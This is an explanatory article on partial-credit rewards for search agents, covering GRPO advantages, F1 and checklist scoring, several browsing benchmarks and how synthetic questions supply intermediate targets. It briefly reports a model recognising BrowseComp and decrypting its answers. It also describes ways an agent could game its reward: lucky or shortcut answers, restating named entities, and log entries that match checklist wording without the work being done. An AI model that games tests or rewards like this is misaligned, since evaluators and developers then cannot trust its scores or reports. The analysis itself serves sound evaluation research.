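# Partial-credit rewards for multi-step search agents: entity matching, sub-goals and their risks

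## Search agents and the reward for a correct final answer

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly reasoning, searching the web and reading pages until it commits to an answer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, contrast it with older systems that fetch documents once and write an answer from them. A search agent instead chooses when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

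Developers mostly teach those choices by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual rule checks only whether the final answer is right. Partial credit adds a score for measured progress along the way, even when the final answer is wrong, because the usual rule ignores that progress.

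### One attempt at a question

The hard questions are multi-hop, meaning the answer depends on several linked facts. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example: who directed the 1997 film whose star won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*? The chain runs from *The Revenant* to Leonardo DiCaprio, then to *Titanic*, then to James Cameron.

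Their agents work in a loop of thought, action and observation. The thought is free text in which the model works out what it knows and what it still needs. The action is usually a call to one of two tools. The search tool takes several queries at once and returns the top ten results for each, with titles, snippets and URLs. The visit tool takes a page's URL and a stated goal, and a second language model extracts the relevant passages. The observation is whatever the tool returns, which is added to the text the model reads before its next thought.

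On the *Revenant* question, the loop might go as follows. The model writes that it needs to identify the actor first, and searches for the Oscar winner. The snippets include DiCaprio's name. The model records it in its next thought, then looks for his 1997 films by visiting a filmography, which lists *Titanic*. One more search returns Cameron's name, the model writes it as the final answer, and the loop ends. The complete record, from first thought to final answer, is called a rollout. The policy is the model under training, treated as a rule for choosing the next piece of text or action given everything so far.

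The subjects of real training questions are harder to identify. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the agent must identify a European naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral, later proposed an international scientific initiative, and received a high honour from a British geographical society. The successful rollout started with four queries at once and took two rounds of searching and two page visits to arrive at Karl Weyprecht.

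The best agents now answer most questions on BrowseComp, a widely used test of hard-to-find facts with short, checkable answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 91.2% for the open-weight Kimi K3. Small models score lower. *Bathys* (2026) reports 66.51% for an agent with 9 billion parameters, on a 200-question subset. Scores on newer tests are also much lower. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on questions they had built from a graph of Wikipedia entities, and the best model scored 34.74%. In *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions in 13 languages, with many questions depending on videos or scanned documents, and the best model scored 31.68%. Neither group tested GPT-6 Astra. The BrowseComp scores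 should also be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers leaking onto the public web, and cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

### Scoring the final answer

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and developers check correctness in several ways. The strictest is exact match. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a program converts the answer to lower case, removes punctuation, and gives a reward of 1 if the result equals any accepted answer and 0 otherwise. This check takes almost no compute, but it can reject a correct answer over an extra word. If the accepted answer is "James Cameron", then "director James Cameron" earns 0.

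Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, use word-level F1 instead. It combines precision, the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the correct answer is "James Cameron", then "Director James Cameron" has precision 2/3 and recall 1, for an F1 score of 0.8. "James Gray", a different director, scores 0.5 because the first name matches. These partial scores measure overlap in the wording of the answer, not progress in the search. Wu and colleagues multiply the score by a format check, so an answer outside the required structure earns nothing.

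The remaining option is to show a language model the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and ask whether the answer is right. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train with such a judge in *Chaining the Evidence*. It tolerates differences in wording but requires an extra model call for every rollout. For short answers, the choice of judge seems to matter little. Aji and colleagues found that swapping judges moved overall scores by at most 0.80 percentage points, although judges that agree can still be wrong.

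### From reward to update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the training method behind most of the work on partial credit for search agents. For each question it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them, and compares each with the others. The comparison yields the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

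Suppose the model makes four attempts at the *Revenant* question and one succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The correct rollout therefore gets $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (This uses the convention in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), which divides by $G$ inside the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$ would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

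Training then raises the probability of the text in the rollout with the positive advantage and lowers it in the others. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the algorithm takes the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to its old one, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ far from 1 in a single update. Zhang and colleagues apply this only to tokens that the model wrote, not to the web pages it read. Within a rollout, every token has the same advantage, from the first search query to the last word of the answer.

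In an all-wrong group, all four answers are wrong, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question adds nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it. A group in which every answer is right also adds nothing, but the model has less to learn from that question.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives a correct rollout's advantage as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ when a share $p$ of the group succeeds. The advantage is 1.73 when one rollout in four succeeds and 2.65 when one in eight does. GRPO therefore reinforces a correct rollout more strongly as successes become rarer, but it provides no signal when every rollout fails.

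Engineers can work around all-wrong groups without changing the reward. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Lin and colleagues describe, samples extra questions and discards those whose answers are all wrong or all right. This fills the update with useful comparisons, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded hard questions, and the computation used on them is wasted. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) addresses how to divide rollouts among questions, since a fixed eight per question can be too few for a hard question and more than necessary for an easy one.

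It is less clear how much the all-wrong groups hurt performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO across training checkpoints and finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions with no correct rollout and relative performance. But a weaker model will have more such questions whatever the cause of its weakness, so the correlation can't show that the missing signal caused the lower performance.

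### Why long searches rarely succeed

Longer chains give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each link right 90% of the time, it completes a three-link chain 73% of the time and a ten-link chain only 35%. This estimate is crude because agents do notice mistakes and go back, but backtracking uses up the budget. In Zhao and colleagues' training setup, a rollout can make up to 40 tool calls, and one that exceeds its limits gets a reward of 0.

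Length contributes to the difficulty, but in the LoHoSearch work, Zhao and colleagues trace difficulty mainly to how many candidates fit a single clue and how many clues must hold at once. A clue that fits thousands of people forces the agent to check and discard many of them, and several such clues may identify someone only in combination. Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both BrowseComp and LoHoSearch. It correctly answered 58.84% of BrowseComp questions and 10.02% of LoHoSearch questions, and its correct attempts averaged 35 tool calls on BrowseComp and 61 on LoHoSearch. *Glasseek* (2026) allows far more steps, with up to 500 interaction turns in a single BrowseComp attempt.

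The small models in many training experiments succeed even less often. The 7-billion-parameter agent of Zhao, Li and colleagues answered 5.7% of BrowseComp questions correctly before reinforcement learning. If every question were equally hard for it, a group of eight rollouts would be all wrong with probability $0.943^8$, or about 63%. Such models also score low on BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. *CAFE* (2026) reports exact-match scores on this benchmark of 4.4% for an untrained 7-billion-parameter model and 6.8% after imitation training and GRPO.

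The 63% is an underestimate, because failures cluster on the same questions. In the LoHoSearch experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 9.3% of single attempts. If every question had the same odds of success, sixteen attempts would leave about 21% of questions without a right answer, but the actual figure was about 62%. Sampling more rollouts therefore helps, but much less than the average success rate suggests. Developers can also train on easier questions, but the agent then loses practice on the hard ones.

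*InfoFlow* (2025) defines reward density as the total reward divided by the total resources used for exploration. If those resources are measured in tool calls, eight rollouts of 40 calls each with one success earn one unit of reward per 320 calls.

### Near-misses and lucky answers

Suppose two rollouts answer the *Revenant* question incorrectly. One finds DiCaprio and then *Titanic*, but misreads the page and names the film's producer. The other misunderstands the question and names the director of *The Revenant*. Both earn a reward of 0, and in the group of four above both get an advantage of −0.58. The first is a near-miss, a rollout that found much of the needed information but still gave a wrong final answer. Training discourages its two good searches as much as its wrong answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues propose to distinguish near-misses from other wrong rollouts by how many of the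 question's known entities they mention.

In a real case from the paper's polar question, a second agent found the right ship and expedition, but then pursued its other leader, Julius von Payer, and gave a wrong answer.

This is a failure of credit assignment, or deciding which actions in a rollout a reward should strengthen or weaken. Wu and colleagues tried to measure it by counting a penalised step as likely correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in some correct rollout for the same question. By this test, 43.97% of one 7-billion-parameter model's penalised intermediate steps were likely correct. The test is rough because correct rollouts also retrieve useless documents, and it doesn't cover questions that no rollout answered correctly. Still, the share is large, and Wu and colleagues found the problem more common in the early rounds, where a later mistake can cause good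 work to be penalised.

Outcome rewards can still reinforce a good first search over enough rollouts. Such a search should appear more often in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones, so its rewards will outweigh its penalties. But this averaging depends on having correct rollouts, and the hardest questions produce hardly any.

The outcome reward can also give full credit for a poor search. A model could answer "James Cameron" by guessing the most famous 1997 film, without finding out who won the Oscar, and still receive the full reward of 1. Zhang and colleagues object that outcome rewards give full credit to shortcuts that ignore most of a question's clues, and to fabrications that happen to be right. Such answers aren't rare. When Aji and colleagues gave their 500 candidate questions to seven models with no internet access, at least one model answered 121 of them correctly, from memory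 or by luck. Their example of luck is naming the right city in Indonesia by chance.

Rewarding correct final answers also doesn't reliably produce careful searching. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with exact match as the only reward and found that in 23.36% of cases it skipped searching, repeated a query or sent an invalid one. Rollouts with these faults were correct 19.78% of the time, compared with 52.04% for the rest. Hard questions may explain some of that gap, since they could cause both bad searches and wrong answers.

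A correct final answer is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the designer's goal, which here is an answer the agent actually found and could support. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Partial scores are also proxies, and they often track the goal less closely. For example, an agent can write "*Titanic*" in its notes without having learned who directed it.

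## Partial scores in search and browsing benchmarks

A right-or-wrong score hides near-misses in evaluation as well as in training, so many benchmarks also report a partial score. This score isn't used to train the agent, so a flaw in it distorts the measurement but doesn't reinforce bad behavior.

Partial scoring is older than today's search agents. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes two examples from 2024. AgentBoard measured progress against hand-written sub-goals, and WebCanvas scored the key states that an agent reached on a website.

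### Lists and tables

Some questions ask for a whole table. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, wrote 200 of them, including one that asks for the date and venue of every Taylor Swift concert over fifteen years (533 rows). Their grading program matches the agent's rows to a reference table and compares the cells, with a language model judging cells where the wording can vary. The success rate counts only tables that match the reference completely. Row F1 and item F1 are the F1 score from before, counted over fully correct rows or correct cells instead of words. If $c$ units are correct, $a$ are in the agent's table and $r$ are in the reference, it simplifies to

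$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a + r}$$

*WideSearch* (2026), a set of test runs by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, includes a task to list the abortion clinics within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, with their counties, addresses, phone numbers and Saturday hours. The reference table has six rows and 30 cells. The agent returned three rows, and the only error in them was one clinic's Saturday hours. Its table counts as a failure, although the item F1 was $2 \times 14/(15+30)$, or 62.2%, and the row F1 works out at $2 \times 2/(3+6)$, or 44.4%.

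*DeepWideSearch* (2025) adds column F1, a score that helps explain such failures. It covers only the columns that identify the entities, here the clinics' names. The Fresno agent found three of the six clinics, for a column F1 of 66.7%. It filled in almost all the details of those three correctly, so its main problem was missing the other three. *Table-as-Search* (2026) uses column F1 to separate finding the entities from extracting their details.

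Splitting F1 into precision and recall also shows where a system improves. In *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a single agent had an item precision of 82.9% and a recall of 70.2% on WideSearch. A system of several cooperating agents raised recall to 79.7% but precision only to 83.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from finding more of the table's items.

Partial scores have risen a lot since 2025, but complete tables are still rare. In the original tests by Wong and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 averaged 52.6% item F1 and completed 4.5% of tables. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84.0% item F1 in OpenRouter's best configuration and completed 21 of 100 tables. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenRouter's agents read search excerpts rather than whole pages, and the questions have been public for a year.

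Much of the remaining gap comes from the number of cells in each table. The English reference tables contain 939 cells on average. If an agent had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each cell right, it would get every cell right in a table of that size only 39% of the time. People working alone, with any tools they liked, scored 82.4% item F1 and got 20% of the tables they tried entirely right.

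The choice of score can also change how agents compare. With the same search provider and budget, Claude Opus 5 was far behind GPT-5.6 Sol on item F1, at 68.2%, but about equal on complete tables, at 20.2%. Item F1 is often the headline number. OpenRouter ranks by it, and *FALCA* (2026) reports it for the English half of WideSearch.

The meaning of "item F1" varies between benchmarks. In *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark, it measures whether the agent listed the right members of the set. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on that measure but 53.7% on row F1, and the project's leaderboard, *Korean Web-Agent Benchmark*, lists it at 19.3% for complete tables. Free-text cells failed most often, and more searching did not close the gap.

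The automatic grading seems good. Wong and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts on 97.8% to 98.3% of judgments, depending on the judge model. An error rate of about 2% barely changes item F1, but a single misjudged cell can change whether a whole table counts as correct, so grading errors can affect the success rate more than those figures suggest.

### Recall of evidence documents

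When the answer is a single name, there are no cells to count, but one alternative is to check which documents the agent found. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *BrowseComp-Plus* by labelling the evidence for 830 BrowseComp questions. They gave o3 each question with its answer and had it look for web pages supporting every clue. Student annotators then marked the passages that justified each clue and checked that the pages together were enough to answer the question. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, in a collection of 100,195. *CORE* (2026) uses the same questions and labels.

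The partial score is recall over the whole search:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{evidence documents retrieved}}{\text{all evidence documents for the question}}$$

An agent that retrieves three of six relevant documents has a recall of 50%. In the 2025 tests with the strongest search engine, Claude Opus 4 averaged 50.8% recall and 36.1% accuracy, and GPT-5 averaged 79.0% recall and 70.1% accuracy.

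Recall can be low even when the answer is correct, though, because an agent can answer from one decisive document, from memory, or from a page that nobody labelled. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, answered 10.4% of questions correctly with a recall of only 7.8%.

The labels are most useful for locating the failure. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of questions when it had to search, and 93.5% when Chen and colleagues simply handed it all the evidence documents. Most of its failures therefore arose during the search, not in combining the evidence into an answer. (Handing over the documents also removed the misleading ones, so some of the difference may come from choosing between sources.)

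The search tool showed the agent only the first 512 tokens of each document, but recall counted a document as found even when the useful passage came later. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer didn't appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contained it.

### Checkpoints on websites

Some web agents have to change something, such as a file or a booking, and their benchmarks check intermediate actions and states. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, set 300 tasks in 20 web applications that they host themselves. People wrote a few checkpoints for each task, and a checkpoint fails automatically if one it depends on has failed. With $n$ checkpoints, and $b_i = 1$ if checkpoint $i$ passes and 0 otherwise, the partial score is

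$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

One task has four checkpoints: the agent views a chat history, it types a given name for a new file, the file contains the new date of a client meeting, and the file exists in the directory. The formula gives typing the name as much weight as saving the file. An agent that reads the chat and types the name but never saves the file scores 0.5, even though the user gets no file.

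In the actual tests, an agent running Kimi 3.1 Pro collected order and contact details from two applications and prepared a sales order in a third, but ran out of steps with the order still marked "Not Saved". Across five coding agents, 375 of the 633 failed runs earned some credit. The partial score correctly distinguishes these runs from ones that achieved nothing, but it doesn't measure how useful the result is.

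The graders make mistakes too. Where possible, a program checks the application's records. If the program doesn't find a checkpoint satisfied and the checkpoint has no single exact result, other graders check it, ending with a language model. This lets correct but unexpected solutions pass, but it also gives failed checkpoints more chances to pass by mistake. Kerboua and colleagues found that their judge model agreed with human labels on 89.5% of checkpoints overall, but agreement ranged from 83.1% to 96.9% depending on which model had produced the run. This variation could distort comparisons between agents.

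Other evaluators use checkpoints only to help decide whether the whole task succeeded. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge makes that decision from the task's key points, screenshots and the agent's actions. The judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 tasks, wrongly passing 7 and wrongly failing 14.

### Rubric trees

An equal-weight average is a poor fit when some requirements are essential. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) handles this with a tree of criteria for each of its 130 search tasks. The smallest criteria are yes-or-no checks on the agent's written answer and the web pages it cites, and each parent combines the scores of its children. Some children are critical, so failing one gives the parent a score of 0. The others earn partial credit. For a parent $v$ with critical children $K$ and non-critical children $N$, the score is

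$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any child in } K \text{ scores below } 1 \\ \text{mean of } s(u) \text{ over } u \in N & \text{if all of } K \text{ pass and } N \text{ is not empty} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one task, the agent must find five pieces of furniture within a budget, and the budget is critical. If four pieces meet their requirements and the total is within budget, the answer scores 0.8. If the total is over budget, it scores 0, regardless of how many pieces meet their requirements. Sub-goals can also be sequential. An agent that has to find a paper and then its first author's email address gets no credit for the address if it found the wrong paper.

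This rule addresses the weighting problem only to the extent that the person marking the critical criteria chooses them well. It also takes a lot of work, since the trees average 50 nodes and the largest has 603. Building the benchmark took at least 1,000 hours.

*Mind2Web 2* reports that its judges are 99% correct, which is probably slightly too high. A human evaluator checked 720 yes-or-no judgments and disagreed with 35, so raw agreement was 95%. A developer of the judging system then reviewed those disagreements with the evaluator, and they attributed 27 to human error. The review covered only the disagreements, so it couldn't catch cases where the evaluator and the judge made the same mistake.

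### How far partial and full success diverge

On WideSearch, WebArena-Pro and Mind2Web 2, a fully successful attempt has a partial score of 1. If $P$ is the average partial score and $s$ is the success rate, the average partial score of a failed attempt is therefore $(P - s)/(1 - s)$. The last column below uses this formula.

| Benchmark and agent | Source | Partial score (%) | Full success (%) | Average score of failures (%) |
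|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch, o3 | Wong and colleagues | 52.6 | 4.5 | 50 |
| WideSearch, Claude Opus 5 | OpenRouter | 68.2 | 20.2 | 60 |
| WideSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenRouter | 84.0 | 21.0 | 80 |
| WebArena-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol | Kerboua and colleagues | 75.0 | 62.3 | 34 |
| WebArena-Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 | Kerboua and colleagues | 73.5 | 62.3 | 30 |
| Mind2Web 2, OpenAI Deep Research | *Mind2Web 2* | 54 | 28 | 36 |

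GPT-5.6 Sol's failed tables are mostly correct, while GPT-6.1 Sol earns about a third of the credit on its failed web tasks. A single wrong cell can fail a table with hundreds of cells, whereas a web task has only a few checkpoints, and missing one can cause the agent to miss others. The difference in partial credit therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol fails more badly. A partial score such as 75% is hard to interpret without the scoring rule, and even harder to compare across benchmarks.

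### Checklists that let the judge abstain

Writing checkpoints for every task takes a lot of work, and many existing benchmarks have none. Qin and colleagues generate checkpoints for existing benchmarks, mainly SkillsBench, a collection of 87 tool-using tasks that aren't specifically about search. People write general rules once, and a language model applies them to each task's instructions and official test program to produce a checklist of 4 to 15 items. Every item must quote the instructions word for word, and a program rejects items whose quotation doesn't appear there. The checklist is fixed before any model reads an agent's run.

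A different language model then reads the log of the run and labels each item yes, no or abstain. It may count tool outputs and file contents as evidence, but not the agent's own claims. It abstains when the log doesn't settle the matter, and the score leaves those items out:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes} + \text{no}}$$

The score excludes abstentions, so four yes labels, two no labels and two abstentions give 0.67. Counting the abstentions as failures would give 0.5. Excluding them avoids penalizing an agent for a sparse log, but one yes and seven abstentions would score a perfect 1, so Qin and colleagues report the share of decided items separately. They also have a version of the score that adds the official result as one more item. In one spreadsheet task, the judge marked all nine items as satisfied but the saved file failed the official test, so this version gave 9/10.

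The checklist score agrees only moderately with the official verdicts. In a random pair of one passing and one failing run, the passing run scores higher about 69% of the time, counting ties as half (chance would be 50%). When the same judge gives a single overall rating instead, the figure is about 62%. In a paired comparison, the checklist's advantage was 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 11.8, so it may not be real.

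Agreement with human judgments is somewhat better. Five annotators compared runs of the same task, and the checklist score matched their preferences 73% of the time, against 61% for the overall rating. But the annotators agreed only moderately with one another about how much progress a run had made. Using only the logs, they gave officially failing runs an average of 7.88 out of 10 and passing runs 8.86. The logs evidently omit much of what decides whether a run succeeds, and no judge can recover that information from the logs alone.

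The judge also makes errors that abstention doesn't prevent. Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive evidence in items it had marked yes with a plausible wrong value, and the judge still marked about 22% of them yes. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, it abstained on 42.1% of items. In 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, it gave both runs the same score.

The checklist picks up differences that a pass rate misses. The same researchers compared runs with and without a "skill", a package of written instructions for the agent. Both runs failed in 879 pairs. The checklist score with the skill was more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% of those pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. Since the gains and losses nearly balance, some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs of the same agent.

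These scores would be convenient training rewards, but some of their designers advise against using them this way. *Mind2Web 2* keeps the grading scripts for 120 tasks private, partly to stop developers from training on them. Qin and colleagues don't recommend rewarding agents with their checklist until someone has tested it in training, because an agent could learn to produce log entries that match an item's wording without doing the work it describes. Other researchers have trained agents on simpler measures of progress. The reward in *WebLeaper* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes the share of a question's required entities that the agent found.

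## Where the intermediate targets come from

To score an agent by the share of required entities it found, a trainer needs a list of those entities. Synthetic questions can supply one with little extra work, because a program makes them by starting from known facts and hiding some of the names. The hidden names are roughly what a solver has to recover. Question builders usually kept only the question and the answer, but Zhao and colleagues, whose agents worked on the polar-expedition question, proposed keeping the hidden names as well.

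### Hiding names in a question

*Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASearcher, an open-source project for training search agents. ASearcher uses a language-model agent to make simple questions harder by rewriting them over several rounds. The agent chooses between injection, which adds a fact about an entity, often in place of its name, and fuzzing, which replaces a detail with something vaguer.

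One seed question asks when Michael P. Hein was born. The first injection replaces his name with a description of him as an Eckerd College alumnus who was the first County Executive of Ulster County, New York. The second swaps in the fact that as County Executive he let the Catskill Mountain Railroad keep running between Kingston and Hurley. Fuzzing then replaces the railroad's name with "a historic mountain railway". Zhao and colleagues use all the entities the agent selected or modified as targets, which here would presumably include Hein and the railroad.

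The rewriting agent keeps a running list of supporting facts, and after each change a language model checks that they still support the answer. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, also tries the question several times without tools. If its answer differs from the reference, another check tests whether that answer is also valid, since fuzzing can loosen a question until several answers fit. From 14,107 seed questions, Gao and colleagues produced 25,624 hard ones, with an average of 4.27 injections and 2.10 fuzzes each. They used the supporting facts only for checking, and trained their agents on the final answer.

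SailorFog-QA starts from a graph of entities and the relations between them. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the builder grows the graph by a random walk from one entity, samples a small part of it, and has a language model write a question around the sampled entities, with vague descriptions in place of specific details. The sampled entities become the target list. The polar question has three targets, each hidden behind one clue: *Tegetthoff*, the International Polar Year, and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal.

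InfoSeek arranges the facts as a tree with the answer at the root. According to *InfoFlow*, InfoSeek's builder extracts entities and relations from a large text collection, grows the tree beneath the answer, blurs the intermediate entities with extra constraints, and has a language model turn the whole tree into one question. *InfoFlow* makes every internal node a sub-goal. For a question whose answer is the album *Contemporary Concepts*, the sub-goals are Stan Kenton, a bandleader, and Gus Arnheim, in whose band Kenton had played piano.

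Intermediate targets can also come from a single path through a knowledge graph. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, use Wikidata, a public database of entities and relations. A language model starts at an entity, looks at up to ten outgoing relations, and picks the one that continues the path most coherently. It repeats this for three to seven steps. In their example, the path runs from Einstein to ETH Zurich, Zurich, Switzerland and Bern. Bern is the answer, and the other four entities, including Einstein, are the targets. The method also adds one to three side branches as plausible wrong turns, and the model being trained writes a question from the result.

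These lists are quick to produce. Wu and colleagues prepared 50,000 graphs in about 15 hours. The graphs also improved the questions. When the model worked from an answer alone, only 8.3% of its early questions were well-formed and answerable.

### Keeping the evidence as well

For 14,000 training questions, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, record where an agent could learn each fact and which facts depend on others, which a list of names doesn't show. They start with pairs of entities that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and have a relation in Wikidata, and they save the passage. They then join these relations into chains or conjunctions. In a chain, the answer to one step becomes the subject of the next, and each step must have exactly one answer. In a conjunction, such as the university that two people both attended, each person must have attended several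 universities, but only one in common. GPT-5.6 Luna describes each starting entity without naming it, and templates assemble the question.

One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Its record has three sub-questions: who the monarch was (Naratheinkha), who his father was (Narathu), and which dynasty the father belonged to (Pagan). For each sub-question, the record stores the answer, the supporting passages and any sub-questions that come before it. The 14,000 questions and another 1,200 held out for analysis contain 44,385 sub-questions, or about 2.9 per question.

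With these records, a trainer can check what the agent retrieved rather than which names it wrote down. But a passage may not support the fact it is linked to, because a sentence can contain two names without stating the relation between them. If Wikidata lists Vienna as a composer's birthplace, a sentence about her concerts in Vienna would satisfy the same-sentence rule.

### Questions with no construction record

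Ordinary users' questions don't come with a target list, and neither do most questions written by hand. Adding one later takes work, as labeling the evidence for BrowseComp-Plus did.

An easier option is to have a language model break the finished question into sub-questions, as Zhang and colleagues do to write the scoring rubrics in *Chaining the Evidence*. This works for any question, but the trainer also needs the answers to the sub-questions. A model can easily derive "Who was the monarch's father?" from the Burmese question, but checking whether an agent has found him requires the name Narathu. The construction record already contains the name, whereas a model working from the finished question has to recall it or look it up, and a mistake would reward agents for finding the wrong person.

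The model that writes the targets afterwards does have one advantage, because it sees the question's final wording. A record kept during construction can stop matching the question as it is rewritten. Eckerd College appears in the first rewrite of the Hein question but not in the last, so a list of every entity used along the way could include a college that no solver has reason to look for.

Another of *InfoFlow*'s examples has a more serious mismatch. The answer is the racehorse Sing Sing, and the sub-goals are Tudor Minstrel and Owen Tudor. The question describes Sing Sing as sired by the winner of the 1941 Epsom Derby. That clue is false, because the winner, Owen Tudor, sired Tudor Minstrel, who sired Sing Sing. The question also describes only one of the two sub-goals, Owen Tudor.

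### Other routes to the answer

The intermediate entities that *InfoFlow* calls "mandatory milestones" are often unnecessary. The Sing Sing question also includes the fact that the horse was the leading British two-year-old of 1959, so an agent could search for that and never name either ancestor. The final Hein question still mentions the County Executive of Ulster County in 2016 and 2018, which identifies him without the railway.

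A tree has exactly one path between any two entities, while denser graphs offer more. *WebSailor-V2* (2025), which introduces a second version of SailorFog-QA, adds links that form cycles, to reflect how facts connect in the real world. On a cycle, an agent can get from one entity to another in either direction and meet different entities on the way. If the target list contains every sampled node, an agent that takes one direction will miss the targets on the other side.

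Wu and colleagues are more cautious and call their targets "approximate waypoints". Like Zhao and colleagues, they give a correct answer the full reward whatever route the agent took. But if two wrong rollouts come equally close to the answer, the one that followed the builder's path still earns more.

The builder's path also seems to predict success only weakly. In one of Wu and colleagues' training runs, the correlation between the share of targets mentioned and a correct answer began near zero or below and rose to only 0.16. They acknowledge that search length may explain some of this correlation, since an agent that searches more tends to mention more entities.

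Requiring particular passages is stricter still. One of Huang and colleagues' questions is where an American historian of film and visual media has been a professor since 1966. An agent trained only on final answers answered correctly after finding an introductory passage that identified him as Robert A. Rosenstone and named Caltech. But it got credit for only one of the two sub-questions, because the record linked the second to another passage about his career.

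Some of the unnecessary targets are still useful for checking an answer. An agent that looks up the railway has confirmed a clue about Hein, and a trainer might want to reward that. If the aim is to make every clue necessary, it is best to enforce this when constructing the questions. Huang and colleagues removed 297 questions whose graphs had detected shortcuts, and their rule for conjunctions ensures that neither branch is sufficient alone. These checks only cover relations in the graph, so an agent can still find a shortcut through other facts on Wikipedia.

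### Names the agent gets for free

The question about *Contemporary Concepts* mentions "Gus Arnheim's band", and Arnheim is also a sub-goal with 0.3 of the total weight. Another InfoSeek question mentions Charles Dickens, who is also one of its sub-goals. If the scoring rule accepts a mention as progress, an agent can earn this credit by restating the question. A trainer could fix this by deleting any sub-goal whose name appears in the question.

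That filter won't catch names that are easy to guess. The polar question mentions one of the highest honours from a major British geographical society, which strongly suggests a Royal Geographical Society medal. The agent that wrongly chose Julius von Payer named the Founder's Medal as one honour to look for before it had established who received it, so its notes contained a listed entity that was only a guess.

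Overlapping names also give the agent unearned credit. Wu and colleagues count a target when its exact title appears anywhere in the agent's reasoning. "ETH Zurich" contains "Zurich", so one mention of the university would cover two of the four targets on the path to Bern.

Final answers can also leak into the questions. Huang and colleagues found the text of an accepted answer in 57 of their 14,000 training questions, although some of these matches were ordinary words that appeared by coincidence.

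### When irrelevant entities do harm

Zhao and colleagues argue that their reward is robust to irrelevant entities on the list, because all the rollouts in a group will probably miss them. Their score divides each rollout's entity match rate by the best rate in its group. If rollout $i$ mentions $k_i$ of $m$ listed entities, and the best rollout mentions $k_{\max}$, the score is

$$\frac{k_i/m}{k_{\max}/m} = \frac{k_i}{k_{\max}}$$

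The length of the list cancels out, so adding names that no rollout mentions has no effect. Adding a name that every rollout mentions is also harmless in an all-wrong group, because it raises every count by one and leaves the advantages unchanged.

Irrelevant names on the list do harm when only some rollouts mention them. If one wrong rollout finds two relevant entities, and another finds one and happens to mention an irrelevant name on the list, both get the same partial credit.

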